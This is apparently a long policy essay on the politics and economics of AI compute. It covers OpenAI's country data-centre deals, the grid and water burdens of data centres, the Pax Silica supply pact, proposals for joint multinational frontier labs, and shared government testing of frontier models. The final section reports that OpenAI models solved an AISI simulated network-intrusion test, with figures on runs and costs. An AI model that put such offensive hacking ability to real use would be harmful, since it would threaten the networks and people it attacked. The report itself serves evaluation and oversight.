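Countries compete to host OpenAI's data centres through OpenAI for Countries, a programme the company runs in coordination with the US government, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says it will expand Stargate AI infrastructure project to the UAE*. The first agreement, in May 2025, was for Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The cluster is part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, which is based on an agreement between the US and UAE governments. The UAE's national AI company, G42, leads the consortium that builds and invests in the campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Emirati money therefore funds the chips, but the US must approve their export.

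OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes computing capacity for users within 2,000 miles of the UAE, an area that includes up to half the world's population. The UAE was also to become the first country with nationwide access to ChatGPT. In exchange, it agreed to invest a dollar in OpenAI's American data centres for every dollar it invested at home, according to Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project*.

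Because of the war, the UAE is replacing its planned single campus of about ten square miles with a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*. An attack could then destroy only part of the capacity, but a very large training job would be harder to run across the separate sites. The first 200 megawatts were almost finished when El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* was published, and an executive at a state AI company said work had never stopped.

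In Norway, the industrial group Aker and the cloud company Nscale would supply the capacity, with OpenAI as a customer. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* gives Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority and offers any surplus to users in the UK, the other Nordic countries and northern Europe. These neighbours would gain when there is spare capacity, but might get nothing in a busy week. Norway's own position is also weaker than that of a EuroHPC host, which has a fixed share of the hours, because Aker and Nscale said only that they would "work to provide" priority access.

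The British plan was more tentative still. OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UK* that it would explore renting up to 8,000 chips from Nscale in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 in time. The chips would run OpenAI's models in Britain for public services, finance, research and national security. Sensitive data could stay in the country, but OpenAI would decide which models to supply and when to update them.

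In a reversal of the usual roles, an Emirati investment fund, MGX, is backing a data centre in France through a French-Emirati joint venture worth more than 30 billion dollars. France can tax and regulate a site on its territory whoever pays for it, but it can claim computing time there only if the contract allows it. A fund that wants only a financial return has no reason to reserve chips, whereas a state fund may want some of the capacity for its own country.

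### Does hosting bring control?

The best argument for hosting is that a government has more power over a company that has sunk billions into its territory than over one that serves it from abroad. The government can inspect the site, tax its operator, keep certain data in the country and insist on local partners. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors compare large hosts to oil exporters. They think even a country with a single-digit share of the world's compute could cause real harm if it could credibly threaten to take that compute offline.

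OpenAI makes a similar case to potential hosts. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a forum in Malaysia that "infrastructure is destiny" and that the company's programme would help countries determine their own future (Fortune, 2025). Kwon was promoting a programme that OpenAI wanted governments to join.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) is more sceptical. Companies now sell governments "sovereign" clouds, models and data centres, and so get to decide what "sovereign" means. The paper compares this to the twentieth-century Middle East, where foreign oil companies obtained exclusive rights to land under concession agreements. The host states remained sovereign in law, but the companies controlled much of what happened in the oilfields. To avoid a repeat, the paper recommends measuring how much technology the companies actually transfer to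 the host state and tracing where the state's data goes.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies had to go where the oil was. A data centre can go wherever there is power, which weakens a host's position before construction. The host's position improves once the data centre is built, but weakens again as the chips age. If the owner has to replace them after four years, as the Carnegie model assumes, the host will soon depend on foreign suppliers and American licences again. They also accept that a host does not automatically control the models on its territory, and that those models fall behind without updates from the provider.

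Hosting therefore gives a state a good deal of power to tax, restrict or close a data centre, but much less to obtain computing from it. A state that wants computing time should negotiate a share before it grants the permits. In the Carnegie model, connecting a 100-megawatt site a year sooner than any other host could is worth up to 543 million dollars to the company, which is a rough guide to how much the state could ask for. That sum would buy about 54 million chip-hours at the starting price. The neighbours have no such bargaining power, even if the site raises their costs.

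### Electricity prices and grid queues

A new data centre can raise electricity prices in a neighbouring country if the two countries share a market. If each country uses 20 gigawatts and a new site in one raises the common price by 1 euro per megawatt-hour, consumers in the other would pay about 175 million euros more a year. Most of that money would go to domestic power stations if the country generated most of its own electricity. If it imported a quarter, about 44 million euros would go to foreign producers.

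New power lines and power stations can also raise households' electricity bills. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) summarises an independent forecast commissioned by Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. The state's electricity demand could double within ten years if unconstrained, chiefly because of data centres. Data centres were paying the full cost of their service under existing rates, but the investment needed for future demand, along with higher energy prices and more exposure to imported power, could still add 14 to 37 dollars to a typical household's monthly bill. Charging each data centre for its own service does not fully protect other customers if growing demand makes the whole system more expensive.

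Data centres' measured share of Ireland's electricity use rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 22 percent in 2024. The Irish regulator projects 31 percent by 2034, based on contracts already signed. The UAE could see an even faster change. Its planned campus at full capacity would use power equal to a quarter of current national demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). If the campus drew 5 gigawatts all year, it would need about 44 terawatt-hours, more than 5 percent of what the six Gulf monarchies together generated in 2023.

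Delays can be worse for neighbours than higher prices, because nobody compensates them for waiting. Data centres west of London helped to use up the local grid's capacity, and from 2022 some housing developers heard that they might wait until 2037 for a connection. Population growth and the shift to electric heating and transport also contributed to the delay. The grid operator allocated capacity to whoever applied first, regardless of how much a delay would harm the others. Queues can also push demand across borders. Some data centre developers are reportedly choosing Belgium because Germany's grid is congested.

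Ireland now makes builders bear more of these costs. A new data centre must provide generation or storage to match the most power it may draw, and add renewable supply. The grid operator also has to consider whether the site is in a congested area. These rules are probably the strongest existing remedy, because the builder adds capacity along with demand. But they don't cover data centres that are already connected, and a company can avoid them by building in a country with weaker rules.

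Charging developers to hold a place in the queue for power is a cheaper remedy. People in the industry told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data-centre power requests disappear when developers have to pay. If that is right, much of the queue consists of speculative or duplicate requests, and removing them helps real users with little harm to anyone.

Giving data centres priority access to the grid is more doubtful. The UK's zones may bring a project forward by five years, but if the grid has no extra capacity, someone else will wait longer. Priority places the burden on the builder only if it has to add supply or give something up when the grid is short of power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest conditions of this kind.

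The most promising condition is flexible demand. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the EU could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if those sites could reduce their demand 1 percent of the time (about 88 hours a year). Shutting down the Carnegie model's site completely for those hours would cost at most $24 million a year, or 1 percent of its initial revenue. An owner that can move urgent work to another site should be willing to accept that cost in return for connecting a year earlier.

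Many American companies avoid the queue for grid connections by generating their own power, usually from gas. This spares the grid for a while but adds emissions. A gas plant that Google is building for a Texas data centre could emit more carbon dioxide each year than the city of San Francisco. Companies that generate their own power also compete with power companies for equipment. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, says it is sold out through 2028.

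Governments could plan power and data centres together. The UAE can do this quickly because its officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, but that priority does not make the builder pay for the delays it causes others. Joint planning among independent states is still mostly at the proposal stage. *Parallel Visions, Shared Pressures* (Miller, Giraud-Reeves and colleagues, 2025) recommends international efficiency standards, stricter rules for contracts through which companies support distant renewable projects, shared export finance, and cooperation on licensing small nuclear reactors. The efficiency standards would place the burden on builders. The contracts would do so only if they led to power stations that would not otherwise be built. Export finance would move some of the risk to taxpayers, and small reactors would come too late to shorten today's queues.

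### Water and emissions

The effect on water depends heavily on how a company cools its chips. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the water use of a small cluster of 1,024 chips by combining their power use with published rates of water use. The cluster would need 20.6 to 34.3 million litres a year with evaporative cooling in the UAE, but about 0.6 million with immersion cooling, in which the chips sit in a liquid that carries away the heat.

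The higher figure is only as much water as about 190 UAE residents use, at the country's average of around 500 litres each a day. But a full gigawatt of chips using the same evaporative system would need about 26 billion litres a year, as much as 140,000 residents. Much of the UAE's drinking water comes from desalination, which takes energy, so a data centre that used a lot of water would also add to demand for power. These are rough estimates for hypothetical clusters, not measurements of Stargate UAE.

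A court case in Chile shows how a host country can make a builder address a data centre's effect on local water. In February 2024 the court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre near Santiago, ruling that the environmental assessment had to consider how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Google withdrew its design and said that a new one would use air cooling. Google therefore bore the cost of saving water, although air cooling can use more electricity and so shift some of the burden to the grid. The people at risk lived in the same country as the court, whereas a community that shares a river with a data centre across a border may find it much harder to get a court to hear its case.

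A data centre's carbon dioxide emissions affect everyone, wherever it is built. By the same modelling, the small cluster would emit 14,330 tonnes a year in Bangladesh, 9,624 in the UAE, 1,964 in Kenya and 412 in Sweden, because these countries generate electricity differently. A government that insists on hosting its own compute may therefore expose the rest of the world to up to 35 times the emissions of a Swedish site. The EU's carbon market makes power stations pay for their emissions, and data centres pay part of that cost through their electricity bills, but a company can avoid the charge by building in the Gulf.

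### Tax breaks that competitors match

When two jurisdictions compete for one data centre, each may offer almost everything it expects to gain. Suppose a site would bring its host $400 million in taxes and other benefits, and the company likes both locations equally. Each government would offer up to $400 million, so the company could end up with nearly all the benefit.

A faster host can keep more of the money. If its speed is worth 100 million dollars to the company, it can win by offering slightly over 300 million in tax breaks, and keep the remaining nearly 100 million for the public. An agreement to cap tax breaks at 50 million would let it keep 350 million. But the cap would fail if a third jurisdiction outside the agreement offered 200 million, because the faster host could offer only 150 million in speed and tax breaks combined.

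EU state-aid law, somewhat like that cap, limits what member states may offer. It can prevent a subsidy race between members such as France and Germany, but it does not bind India, the UAE or American states. A limit on tax breaks protects neighbours' budgets and leaves the company to pay more of its own costs when the competition is within the EU, but it may only change where the company builds when there are rivals outside.

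It is harder to say how far competition has raised tax breaks. The Carnegie figure of $338 million is the value of typical American state tax breaks to a site's owner, but some of those breaks might exist even if states did not compete. Some sites might also have come without them, in which case the tax break moves money from the public to the company without changing where it builds. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that governments might agree on how to tax AI agents to avoid a race to the bottom, but such an agreement would probably need a group as broad as the G7 or the OECD.

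### Scarce chips and Pax Silica

A very large campus also takes chips that other buyers want. According to Syed and colleagues, the UAE campus is supposed to hold 2.5 million Nvidia chips at full size. Even if each chip counts as only one H100, that is more compute than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. Buyers who are outbid can offer more, but a country without an export licence may be unable to buy chips at any price.

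Large transformers are scarce too. The average wait for one in North America has risen from one year before the pandemic to more than two years. Data centres are one cause, along with a shortage of skilled workers and uncertainty over tariffs. The longer wait delays new housing and factories that need a grid connection.

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and energy for AI. The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026). Ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the UK. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to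 sign the following week, according to Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*.

The signatories agreed to draw up a joint list of technologies and supply chains that need more protection. They also promised stronger safeguards against theft and illicit transfers, and will share information about where supplies depend too much on one source, as Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports. They plan five working groups, which The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* says will cover policies that favour innovation; AI adoption; supply-chain cooperation; "safe harbours" and supply-chain hubs; and security.

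These measures could reduce shortages if they lead to new mines and factories or stop smugglers from diverting chips. Sharing information could also keep several countries from investing in the same part of the supply chain while neglecting another. But none of the groups has a stated task of dividing scarce chips among the members, and a country that orders a million chips does not have to compensate its partners for the longer wait. The pact is intended to protect members from outsiders, especially China, rather than from one another.

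Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing before the declaration, called Pax Silica a good first step but saw few signs of how Washington would put a broader coalition into effect. They favour a shared fast track for allied investments, which would save companies time but would not make them pay for the power or water they use. They also suggest that the United States negotiate preferential access to chips with its partners, perhaps in return for common security standards at data centres. Such standards would make builders pay for better security, which benefits everyone who relies on the same technology. Chips would still be scarce, and countries outside the group would bear more of the shortage.

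## Could several states build one frontier facility together?

Pax Silica leaves its members to build or buy their own compute. Some researchers want governments to jointly pay for a facility that trains frontier models. No such facility exists, though by December 2026 seven European governments had launched a joint AI laboratory with far fewer resources than the leading labs.

### The proposals

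*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025) is the most detailed plan for countries outside the United States and China. It addresses "AI bridge powers", countries with researchers, data and compute but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. If they adopt American or Chinese models, they may later lose access or face worse terms, but they may fall behind economically and militarily if they don't. The paper proposes a partnership that trains its own frontier models at a few core sites and licenses them to its members.

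The economic case rests on the difference between training and inference costs. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the plan on the OECD's AI policy website, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so ten countries that split a training run of 6.6 billion dollars would pay 660 million each. Each could then run the model at home, at a cost that depends on how many users it has there. The website publishes outside contributions, so the plan is not OECD policy.

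*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. The partnership would start with a pilot project, grow if the pilot worked, absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Training would take place at heavily guarded facilities. Members would join mainly to get access to advanced chips. Belfield thinks one joint project would be safer and more legitimate than rival projects run by technology companies or single states.

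People use the slogan "CERN for AI" for different plans. It refers to the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, and European researchers have used it since 2018 for a public research centre with open results. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, used it in February 2025 for the gigafactories, which are to be mainly private. In *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025), the Commission also promised a European AI Research Council to pool resources. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes an EU-led group with countries such as Canada, India and Japan. Members would share development costs and pursue cheaper or neglected lines of research, such as AI for robots.

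Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to cooperate without a joint institution. Their governments would fast-track one another's investments, support weak parts of the supply chain, and do safety research together. Companies would continue to build and own the clusters.

| Proposal | Members | Owner and site | Cost | Purpose | Relation to labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | Bridge powers, not named individually | The partnership; a few core sites | No budget; a leading cluster projected at $20.6 billion in 2028 | Frontier models under shared control | Independent of US and Chinese labs; licenses models to members' firms |
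| Belfield | The United States and its allies | Public-private partnership; guarded facilities | Hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if trends continue | One secure project instead of several rivals | Labs take part, and their projects eventually merge into it |
| CERN for AI | Mainly European states | Usually a public centre | Varies | Open research | A public alternative |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | Democracies | Companies; many separate sites | Mostly private | Keep most compute in democracies | Labs and cloud companies remain the builders |

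### What governments had agreed by December 2026

On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. It will set up a non-profit laboratory owned by a consortium of states, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The laboratory will choose its own projects and divide computing time among them. It is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

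The first phase is supposed to bring in more than a billion euros' worth of resources. Private partners account for about 800 million of that over five years, in money, computing time and engineering help. The founding partners include the American chip company AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group. The seven governments have so far committed themselves to an organisation more than to any amount of compute. They may add 100 million hours of GPU time a year for five years, but Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* reports that they are still analysing the idea. They have not announced which country would supply how many hours, or where.

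EFAI also has a different aim from the plan for bridge powers. Its founders want it to work on models of the physical world, new learning methods and tools for science, rather than mainly on rivals to today's chatbots. This resembles the open-research version of CERN for AI, although the founders have not yet decided how to license the results.

EFAI is probably the successor to a project that France, Germany and the Commission planned to launch in the first quarter of 2026. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* called that project the world's best-funded non-profit AI initiative. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* describes similar plans for a non-profit laboratory. If EFAI is the same project, its launch was delayed by at least eight months.

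Other commitments are firmer but smaller, or do not create a joint facility:

- **LUMI-AI:** Finland, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland will host a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland from the second half of 2027. IT-Online's *AMD to power Europe’s next-gen LUMI-AI supercomputer* (2026) gives the contract as 387.8 million euros, half of it from EuroHPC.
- **EUROPA:** In June 2026 the Commission gave this Italian-led consortium up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's capacity for a year. The consortium will train an open model with 400 billion parameters in all 24 official EU languages, according to AI Central's *Sovereign Compute*.
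- **Canada and EuroHPC:** Canada has joined EuroHPC, so its researchers and companies can apply for time on JUPITER. Its AI minister is open to linking a future Canadian machine to the network, as BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* reports.
- **Canada and Germany:** The two governments signed a declaration of intent on compute, research and talent in February 2026, according to Global News' *Canada-Germany AI declaration signals further drift away from U.S*.
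- **Cohere:** Canada will invest up to 1.6 billion Canadian dollars in this Toronto company, which is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha, according to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*. This supports a national champion with a foreign partner.
- **AI for science:** The European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* sets aside 107 million euros for a pilot.

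Belfield's project has no real counterpart yet. At the 2026 G7 summit in France, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition, but its purpose would be to protect against AI's risks, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.

### Could the members afford it?

Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of the largest training run and the largest cluster from past growth. Training costs grow 2.4 times a year and cluster costs 1.9 times:

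| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The two rows overlap because the cost of a run includes part of the cost of the chips. Neither row includes salaries, and a lab may pay for several runs a year. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the method is unreliable and cite other forecasts many times higher.

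The 5.7 billion dollars projected for a cluster in 2026 looks too low. EuroHPC expects a gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalents to cost 4 to 5 billion euros or more. Even at half that price per H100-equivalent, a site with the 1.4 million that Epoch AI projected for Colossus 2 would cost 28 to 35 billion euros. Buildings and power equipment explain only part of the difference. A partnership that wanted to match the leaders in 2028 should therefore expect to pay far more than 20.6 billion dollars.

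Rich countries could still afford it. The EU, the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea together produce roughly 30 trillion dollars a year, so spending 100 billion dollars over four years would cost them less than 0.1 percent of their output. Their current plans are much smaller and more scattered. At full size, the EU's seven planned gigafactories would together have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 43 percent of the projected capacity of Colossus 2. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* puts American technology companies' planned data-centre spending for 2026 at more than 600 billion dollars, about 20 times the headline cost of the European programme.

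The gap is even wider for EFAI. A billion euros over five years is 200 million a year, while Anthropic agreed to pay up to 15 billion dollars a year just to lease xAI's clusters. At 1.15 dollars to the euro, that is up to about 65 times as much.

Computing power can be compared more directly. The number of calculations in a training run is roughly

number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

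At 40 percent of peak speed, 600,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. That is about 100 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, so a combined European effort could train a very large model. But Belfield thinks a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations may be possible by 2030, which would take the same chips 27 years.

EFAI's possible 100 million GPU-hours equal about 11,400 chips running all year. If the chips were all H100s and the laboratory gave up every other experiment that year for a single run, it could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, just enough to cross the 10²⁶ threshold above which California's law on frontier models applies. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, estimate that neither Cohere nor the French developer Mistral had crossed that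 threshold by July 2026.

Supporters reply that a partnership does not have to match American spending. DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for less money, as Abecassis and colleagues point out, and a public project could concentrate on reliability or new methods. They add that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent, because it counts people like a Canadian who has worked in California for twenty years. Good ideas can reduce the compute needed for a given result, but a rival with more chips can use the same ideas once it learns of them.

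### Training one model in several countries

If the partners trained a model across several national sites, they would not have to choose just one. Usually, each site holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every training step, the sites exchange their proposed changes to the model's parameters (its weights), average them and continue from the same version.

The changes are large. For a model with a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, a site has to send about 2 terabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits a second. If a step takes 20 seconds to compute, the chips spend 89 percent of their time waiting. In general, the share of time lost is

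(*S*/*B*) / (*Ht* + *S*/*B*)

where *S* is the size of the exchange, *B* is the speed of the link, *t* is the time per step, and *H* is the number of steps between exchanges. A link ten times as fast would reduce the loss to 44 percent. Exchanging changes only once every 100 steps, over the original link, would reduce it to about 7 percent.

Google DeepMind researchers published a method of this second kind, DiLoCo, in 2023. They cut communication about 500-fold with little loss of quality, though on models with at most 400 million parameters. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents. EUROPA's planned model is 40 times larger. Google had already trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several of its own data centres, so one owner with excellent private links can train a very large model across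 several sites.

Longer gaps between exchanges let the sites' copies of the model drift apart, which makes averaging them less effective. The sites must also wait for the slowest one unless the method tolerates late results, so a country with older chips could delay the others. Every site needs enough memory for the whole model and holds a copy of its weights, so the weights are only as secure as the least secure site.

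French and British institutions are working on a way to pool compute without sharing sensitive data. In federated learning, each country trains a model on data that stays at home and shares only the changes to the model. Abecassis and colleagues cite a project between GENCI, France's national supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol as evidence that countries can already pool compute in this way. The shorter version on the OECD's website describes the project more cautiously, as a collaboration that will study such methods. The project does not yet show that two countries can train a frontier model together.

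Much other work is easy to divide. National sites could run small experiments, generate practice data, test versions of the model or serve users while one large site handles the main training run. A sensible partnership would therefore concentrate the chips for large runs and spread out the rest, close to the "semi-distributed" structure that Abecassis and colleagues recommend.

### Rules from physics and satellites

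Abecassis and colleagues name CERN and Intelsat among their precedents, but discuss only CERN's rule for contributions. CERN's member states pay in proportion to their national income, averaged over recent years, on a scale that its Council revises every three years. Each state has one vote, regardless of how much it pays. Income is easy to measure and hard for a government to misstate, so the rule avoids the problem Samuelson described, in which members understate how much they value a shared good.

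Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites, tied ownership to use. Under the agreements that took effect in 1973, each member's share of the investment matched its share of the traffic. As traffic changed, members whose share grew paid in more, and those whose share shrank got money back. Voting power on the board followed the investment shares, but no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes.

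The two rules can divide the same bill very differently. Suppose four members build a cluster for 20.6 billion dollars:

| Member | Share of income | Share of use | Payment by income | Payment by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | $8.2 billion | $4.1 billion |
| B | 30% | 30% | $6.2 billion | $6.2 billion |
| C | 20% | 10% | $4.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| D | 10% | 40% | $2.1 billion | $8.2 billion |

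Member A might leave under the first rule because it pays twice what its use would justify. Under the second, member D, which is small but enthusiastic, pays the most and has the most votes.

The computing grid for CERN's Large Hadron Collider links about 170 computing centres in more than 40 countries, and each country buys and runs its own machines. The physics collaborations estimate how much processing and storage they will need, and independent experts review the requests. Funding agencies then pledge capacity for the coming year, and a review board compares the pledges with the approved needs. If approved needs are 100 units and pledges come to 85, everyone can see the shortfall in time to find more capacity or cut the programme. The pledges are not legally binding, but all the partners would see if a country repeatedly fell short.

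None of these arrangements fits frontier AI well. CERN's convention requires it to publish its results and bars it from military work, whereas a frontier laboratory would have to guard its model weights, and every member's armed forces would be interested in its work. Physicists can also use an accelerator for decades, while AI chips need replacing after about four years, so a CERN-style AI laboratory would have to ask its members for most of the hardware cost again each time.

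Use of Intelsat was easy to measure, and every call needed someone at the other end, which gave the United States a reason to include other countries. A frontier model is useful to its owner even if no other country has it. The partners must also pay for training before they know how much they will use the model. If shares were based on use, a member that switched to an American model would reduce its contribution just when the project needed the money.

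The LHC grid works because computers can analyse each particle collision independently, so its centres need little contact with one another, unlike sites that share a training run. Its pledge system would suit work that a partnership can divide, such as inference, small experiments and testing. It could also be useful to EFAI, whose members have yet to decide who will supply its GPU-hours. For the main training cluster, basing members' payments on their income seems the better starting point because nobody knows how much each member will use it, with usage fees for inference once there is a model to use.

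### Delay, sites and leaks

A joint project may be too slow. CERN's Council approved the LHC in 1994, and the machine started up in 2008. An EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China in Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), published the week EFAI launched. In the cost projections above, a partnership that raised $10.8 billion to match the leading cluster of 2027 but opened a year late would have spent only about half as much as the 2028 leader. Delay already affects the plan for bridge powers, which relied on five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. The tender was still open in late 2026, and the first phase requires no more than 40,000 H100-equivalents per site.

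Intelsat shows that governments can move faster. Eleven countries signed interim agreements in August 1964, left the permanent rules for later and had a satellite in orbit the following April. But Comsat, the American company that managed the system and held most of the initial shares, had already ordered the satellite. The example therefore supports Belfield's plan better than a partnership of equals. Bridge powers could gain time by renting compute at first, as Abecassis and colleagues suggest, though they would then depend on the foreign owners they hoped to escape.

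Disputes over the site are likely too. Four places competed for CERN before its founders chose Geneva in 1952. Members also want contracts for their companies, so CERN tracks how much of its spending goes to each country. In some tenders, a firm from a country that has received too little can win by matching a lower bid from elsewhere. Rules like this keep members committed without splitting up the laboratory. They would help less with an AI cluster, where most of the money goes to chip companies outside the partnership. Abecassis and colleagues would let members contribute people, data or computing in place of money, which would give countries without a core site a visible role.

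Leaks are harder to deal with. Belfield noted in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, where a lab could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. A multinational laboratory would also have to trust employees and officials from many countries. Concentrating work at one site reduces the number of places to defend, and governments can vet staff more thoroughly than companies can. But the bridge powers' plan appeals to its members partly because each could run the finished model at home, which would put the most valuable secret in every member's data centres. Serving everyone from one secure site would be safer, but the other members would depend on the host to keep the service running.

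### American chips and foreign models

A partnership without the United States would still need American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. The first European projects confirm this, since the American company AMD supplies LUMI-AI and is a founding partner of EFAI. The US government could block future deliveries if it objected to what the partners were doing. At the Paris summit, von der Leyen said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year (Boursorama, *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets*, 2026).

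The best reply is that depending on a foreign supplier for new chips is less dangerous than depending on it for a running service. Chips already installed keep working, so a cut-off would do its damage over several years rather than overnight. Europe also has bargaining power, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs. Belfield's plan avoids the conflict by including the chip supplier, but allies would still depend on the plan's leading member.

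Some critics doubt that middle powers should try at all. Schwab and colleagues report the view of Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, that the drive for sovereignty is a miscalculation and that these countries would do better to govern how people use AI. Buying American models or adopting open ones is also much cheaper than building a frontier model. Abecassis and colleagues reply that providers can withdraw a service, that licences for open models restrict some uses, and that governments may stop companies from publishing the most dangerous models. They say open models lag behind closed ones by about three months for some capabilities in one passage, and by more than six months in another. If the shorter lag held, many civilian users would have little reason to pay for a joint frontier model, and the case for building one would rest mainly on defence and on insurance against losing access.

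Other Europeans want more compute but don't require it to be in a single facility. A group that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager proposed that Europe hold 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030 (Stanciuc 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*). The EU now has less than 5 percent. If world capacity doubled every year for four years, Europe's would have to grow at least 48-fold to reach 15 percent.

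### Would one more project add to the race?

A new frontier developer could make the others hurry, as in the earlier two-state model with a negative spillover. A bridge-power project that reached the frontier would add a competitor and might publish or leak methods that speed up everyone else. If it stayed well behind, it would put little pressure on the leading labs but would also give its members less of the independence they were paying for.

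Abecassis and colleagues expect a responsible public project to attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of private labs, so companies would have to improve their own conduct to keep them. They also think members would have more say over international rules. At a meeting in Ottawa that BetaKit attended, a policy adviser said that nothing would happen if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, because Canada lacks the chips to give it leverage. That is a fair point about bargaining power, but governments that had just spent tens of billions of dollars on a frontier model might not want to use that power to slow down.

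Belfield's proposal addresses the charge more directly because it would eventually replace competing projects instead of adding one. Fewer developers would then have a reason to cut corners to release first. But China might see a merged American and allied project as a greater threat than several private labs and speed up in response. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase, after the allied project has absorbed the others, so the race with China could continue through years of construction.

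Phillips-Robins and colleagues say they want democracies to gain ground on authoritarian states, not to speed up construction overall, and argue that a comfortable lead leaves more time for safety. The faster approvals they propose would probably speed up overall construction anyway, unless something else held it back. The founders of a joint facility could instead agree in advance to buy no more than a fixed amount of compute, to let outside inspectors verify that limit, and to shut down an equivalent national project for each one they start together.

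## How do governments share the work of testing frontier models?

Governments have made more progress in testing frontier models together than in building them together. Ten public institutes belong to a testing network that has run three joint exercises and published common guidance. They have good reason to cooperate, because a hard test takes months to build and may be useful only briefly. But they have no agreement to accept one another's results.

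### What a test costs and how soon it wears out

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network meant to be its hardest test of hacking ability. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. A model starts on an attacker's computer with access to the network but no login. It must obtain the scrambled password of the chief administrator of the company's research computers. AISI planted no weakness for the model to find, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

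AISI took five months to design, build and secure the network (The Straits Times, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, 2026). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026), but two OpenAI models did so the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of 168 dollars. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it completed, at 42.6 hours and 429 dollars, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

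The computing was therefore very cheap. If the median is typical, all 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about 2,000 dollars. The main expense was the time of the people who built the test, and the cost of each result depends on how long that work stays useful:

cost per model = *F*/*n* + *r*

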